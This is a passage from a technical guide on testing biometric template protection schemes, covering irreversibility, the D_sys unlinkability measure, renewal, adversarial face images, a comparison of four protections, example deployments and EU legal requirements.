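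The second factor depends on the threshold. In the Ethiopian test with an overlap of 5, the attack inverted 0.8% of templates at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and 34.6% at 1 in 1,000, because the looser threshold accepts rougher copies. With an overlap of 4 or less, it inverted almost none. These low rates are probably out of date, because Stragapede and colleagues used the older solver, and the newer one by Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues inverts most templates made with random keys. The aid system combines seven numbers at a time instead of five, so its rates need to be measured again.

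Theoretical figures also need careful interpretation. For one scheme, Gomez-Barrero calculates a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰'⁹⁶⁰ that an attacker with the key reconstructs the original template. The calculation counts how many originals lead to the same protected template, so it covers exact recovery but not a near match that would pass at login. She also notes that neighbouring parts of a biometric template are correlated, and that nobody has proposed a general way to account for this.

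Formally, irreversibility also covers sex, age and ethnicity, so the tester should try to predict them from the template. One way is to submit many faces with known attributes and compare their scores. If women's faces score higher on average, the template probably belongs to a woman. According to *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021), this should work on some keyed transformations, but not on key binding, which returns no scores, or on homomorphic encryption. Encryption prevents the attack only if the attacker never sees the decrypted scores.

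### Unlinkability as a number

To test unlinkability, the tester enrols the same people in several imaginary applications with different keys, then plays a thief who compares records across them. A *linkage function* gives each pair of records a score s. It can be the system's own comparison or an attack designed for the scheme. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2023), in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, turn these scores into a measure that they first published in 2018 and that the revision of ISO/IEC 30136 includes. It starts from the likelihood ratio:

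LR(s) = p(s | same person) / p(s | different people)

The linkability of one score is then

D(s) = 0 if ω · LR(s) ≤ 1, otherwise 2 · ω · LR(s) / (1 + ω · LR(s)) − 1

where ω is the probability, before seeing the score, that two records belong to the same person, divided by the probability that they don't. The linkability of the whole system, D_sys, is the average of D(s) over pairs from the same person. It runs from 0 (unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable).

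Suppose that a tester sorts the scores into four bands and sets ω to 1.

| Linkage score | Same person | Different people | LR | D | Share × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 54% | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 30% | 15% | 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Highest | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

D_sys is 0.10 + 0.18, or 0.28. The thief learns little from most pairs, but a pair in the highest band is 20 times as likely to come from one person as from two.

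D_sys depends heavily on the choice of ω. For a thief who looks for one person among N records in another database, ω = 1/(N − 1). With 1,001 records that is 0.001, so ω · LR never exceeds 0.02 and D_sys falls to 0. Even so, one time in five the right record lies in the highest band with only about ten others, which cuts the thief's candidates from 1,001 to 11. A vendor's low D_sys may therefore reflect a small ω, so buyers should ask for the result at ω = 1, which the framework treats as the worst case.

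Gomez-Barrero and colleagues applied the measure with ten keys. Face templates protected with Bloom filters scored 0.07 when the linkage function was the system's own comparison, and 0.25 when an attacker with the key first reconstructed the unprotected templates. The protection should be judged by the higher score, because an attacker will use the best method available. A score of 0 applies only to the linkage function and attacker tested. Iris codes combined by XOR with secret random strings scored 0, but anyone who has the strings can undo the XOR and compare the original codes.

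Older tests of unlinkability can miss a serious weakness. For one finger-vein scheme, the equal error rate rose from 1.91% to 4.48% when the records had different keys. Under these tests, the scheme would count as unlinkable because matching had become harder, but its D_sys was 0.92 on a scale from 0 (fully unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable).

A system can also have a low D_sys because its recogniser is poor. The unprotected fingerprints from Ghana scored only 0.277, compared with 0.757 for the unprotected faces, because the recogniser could barely match fingerprints. A report should therefore give D_sys without protection next to the protected figure, which was about 0.08 for the Ethiopian faces. Badly chosen keys raise D_sys. In an example Gomez-Barrero cites, one scheme scored 0.02 with proper keys and 0.45 with keys that made templates collide.

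The measure compares two records at a time. *On Measuring Linkability of Multiple Protected Biometric Templates Using Maximal Leakage* (Shahreza, Shkel and Marcel, 2024) proposes another measure for cases where a thief holds more than two.

### Renewal, speed and storage

ISO/IEC 24745 distinguishes *revocability*, the ability to stop an old record from working, from *renewability*, the ability to create a new one for the same person. To test both, the tester treats a set of records and keys as stolen, cancels them and enrols the same volunteers again from new photographs. The old records should no longer grant access, and inputs recovered from them should match the new records no more often than strangers do. The tester should also time the exercise and count how many people had to come back, since a renewal that requires a million people to return may never be carried out.

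ISO/IEC 30136 adds *template diversity*, the expected number of independent protected templates that one biometric can produce. PolyProtect can order its exponents in only 120 ways when it combines five numbers, and in 5,040 ways when it combines seven. The coefficients add many more keys, but the slow search for good keys shows that most keys are weak.

Speed tests should cover the whole transaction at the busiest hour, and storage estimates should include keys, helper data and any second copy of the database. Identification can be far slower than verification. If each person has a separate PolyProtect key, a search of a million people takes a million transformations of the probe, one with each key, because the person's identity isn't yet known.

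### Missing tests and missing code

Few published schemes have undergone all these tests. *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* tabulates 40 entries, some covering two papers by the same team. Eleven were tested experimentally for irreversibility and eight for unlinkability. Only two had both experiments and an accuracy test. Seven of the 40 use homomorphic encryption, for which a mathematical argument is the appropriate evidence, but 22 others also had no irreversibility experiment.

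The survey also looked for public code, data and test procedures, and concluded that most of the results would be difficult to replicate. Published accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because they come from different recognisers, photographs and thresholds. A buyer can get comparable figures by asking each vendor to protect the same embeddings and running the tests independently.

PolyProtect's code is open source. According to da/sec's *Measuring Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, the code for D_sys is free for teaching and research but not for commercial use, so a vendor must get permission or program the formula itself. Lack of demand may be the larger obstacle. Biometric Update's *Researchers warn biometric template protection still not adopted by industry* reports that many organisations deploying biometrics do not see why templates need protection.

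### Does template protection stop adversarial inputs?

Template protection generally does not stop adversarial attacks. *Biometrics* (2021) places these attacks at the network that computes the template, and template theft at a later stage. The altered picture has therefore already produced a misleading embedding before the protection is applied.

A protection scheme that preserves the recogniser's decisions also preserves its mistakes, including accepting an attacker's picture. Suppose such a picture, x′, has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the victim's reference. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation produce the same score, apart from rounding, so the system accepts the picture at a threshold of 0.7. BioHashing converts the 41-degree angle between the two embeddings into a difference of about 23% of the bits. A genuine photograph with a cosine of 0.75 differs by the same 23%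 on average, so no threshold can separate it from the attacker's picture. Key binding releases the key to any sample close enough to the enrolled one.

Protection can still make an attack harder to prepare. It may deny the attacker a stolen template to use as a target, although a photograph of the victim works as well. A system that hides its match scores stops attacks that need them, and a key stored on the victim's phone stops anyone who doesn't have the phone.

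*Optimizing Key-Selection for Face-based One-Time Biometrics via Morphing* (Osorio-Roig, Ghafourian and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest experiment on a protected system. The scheme blends each face with another person's before recognition. The second face acts as the key and changes at every attempt. The attacker saw the similarity scores and adjusted the picture over 30 attempts.

| System | FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 | Attacks accepted |
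|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| Random key | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| Most dissimilar face as key | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Most dissimilar face of the opposite sex | 1.3% | 7.6% |
| Random face of the opposite sex | 1.1% | 8.9% |

The paper says the attacks were about seven times less successful against the protected versions, but its results show a factor of two to three. It also reports that three versions blocked every attack at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. However, the threshold for that rate came from only 4,550 comparisons between different people, far too few to measure a rate that low. At that threshold, the three versions also rejected 11% to 16% of genuine users.

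The remaining benefit probably comes from changing the key at every attempt, so that the target changes during the attacker's search. But most protected systems keep the same key for years. The attack also did not average over many possible keys, as an adaptive attacker would. There appear to be no comparable experiments for key binding, homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation.

The operator should therefore save the altered pictures from the white-box and transfer tests and submit them to the finished system at its own threshold. The operator can expect roughly the same success rate. If it is much lower, the operator should check whether the system also rejects more genuine users, and then repeat the attack with the protection included in the attack's objective.

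### The four protections compared

The figures below come from the experiments in the preceding sections, on different data and hardware, so they indicate scale and not rank.

| | Keyed transformation | Key binding | Homomorphic encryption | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy cost | Small to large; PolyProtect with selected keys rejects 1.5–13.7% of genuine users | Often large; best fingerprint error rate 1.54%, against under 0.2% unprotected | None in principle; up to about 1 point in searches after rounding, at an FPIR of 1 in 100 | None in principle |
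| Basis of security | Difficulty of solving for the template, usually without proof | Entropy left after the helper data | A hard mathematical problem | Parties that do not collude |
| Key to be guarded | Transformation key | None, though many schemes add a token or password | Decryption key | None, but the shares must stay apart |
| Speed | Close to unprotected for one comparison | Under a millisecond to a minute per login | 0.13–0.75 seconds per million faces if the server sees the query | 32 people against 4.2 million iris codes in 1.94 seconds, on 24 graphics processors |
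| Main known attack | Inversion once the key leaks | Trying strangers' samples offline; comparing several records | Theft of the key; recovery from scores or decisions | Collusion; a false answer from one party |

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are the best-supported protections for a central database. They lose their advantage over other protections if the operator cannot keep the key separate from the encrypted templates, or the shares separate from each other.

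### Three deployments

A phone that unlocks by face recognition should store and compare the template inside its protected processor. This is one of eleven arrangements of storage and comparison listed in ISO/IEC 24745, and it leaves no central database to steal. Homomorphic encryption would add little, because the decryption key would sit in the same phone. Key binding would protect less well than the hardware, because the FMR limits the strength of the key. The processor can instead hold a long random key, release it after a match and count failed attempts. Testers should spend most of their effort on masks, patterns worn by an attacker and the passcode that lets somebody enrol another face.

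**Verifying a bank's customer remotely.** For everyday logins, the bank should rely on the phone's own biometric match and a cryptographic key stored in the phone, so that the bank holds no template. Verifying a customer who has lost their phone is harder because the key is lost too. Many passports carry a signed photograph on a chip, so the bank can compare a new picture of the customer with that photograph and delete the template afterwards.

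If too many customers lack such a passport, the bank needs a central store of templates. Homomorphic encryption suits this because each login needs only one comparison and a million encrypted templates take up only 16 GB. A separate organisation should hold the decryption key in tamper-resistant hardware and return only the match decision. These measures do not stop an injected video or an adversarial image file, so the bank should spend at least as much on securing the capture as on protecting the templates.

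**Searching a border or aid register.** A border authority has data centres, permanent staff and other agencies that can guard a key. It can use homomorphic encryption with the key held by a second agency, or secret sharing if several agencies or states already run the register together. If search time grew in proportion to the number of faces, searching ten million at IDFace's fastest rate would take about 1.3 seconds on one desktop processor. The records may stay sensitive for decades, which rules out Paillier.

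An aid agency may have none of these things. Stragapede and colleagues needed a system that works offline on cheap phones, and assumed that a thief could steal a phone and extract every secret on it. They point to Afghanistan, where the Taliban used biometric devices left behind by the US Army to find people connected with the army. Their team and Krivokuća Hahn's both rejected homomorphic encryption, because it is slow and its key would not be safe, and chose PolyProtect.

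That choice is reasonable for offline work, but no template protection can stop someone who steals a phone that identifies people offline from using it to identify them too. PolyProtect can at best limit what else the thief learns, such as what the other people on the list look like. The agency should therefore load each phone with only the people expected at one site, delete the list after the distribution, and keep the full register elsewhere. Where a paper or plastic card would prevent enough double claims, it is safer than any of these schemes.

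### What European law requires

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. According to recital 51, a photograph counts as biometric data only when processed by technical means that allow unique identification. Busch writes that an operator who uses biometrics for authentication must also offer a non-biometric alternative. These rules still apply to a system with protected templates, because a record that the operator can match to a person remains personal data.

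The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied the GDPR to face recognition for airport passengers in its Opinion 11/2024. It found that storing a template only on the passenger's device could comply. Storing encrypted templates centrally could also comply if only the passenger held the key to their template and the operator added further safeguards. The Board rejected central databases, at the airport or in the cloud, that the operator could search without the passenger's key.

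The opinion does not cover border checks by public authorities or bank logins, but its reasoning supports storing templates on a phone or passport chip rather than in a bank's database. Homomorphic encryption would probably not have changed the outcome if the operator held the key, because the passenger still would not control it.

The EU's AI Act deals with attacks more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality among the threats to address. It sets no numerical limit, so the provider has to justify the thresholds and test results. The high-risk uses in Annex III include remote biometric identification, such as watch-list cameras, and many systems that identify people in migration and border control. Annex III excludes systems that only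 verify a claimed identity, so it normally doesn't cover phone unlocking and bank logins.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A provider should check the consolidated text before relying on that date. The original Act also gives AI components of the EU's large border and asylum databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027.
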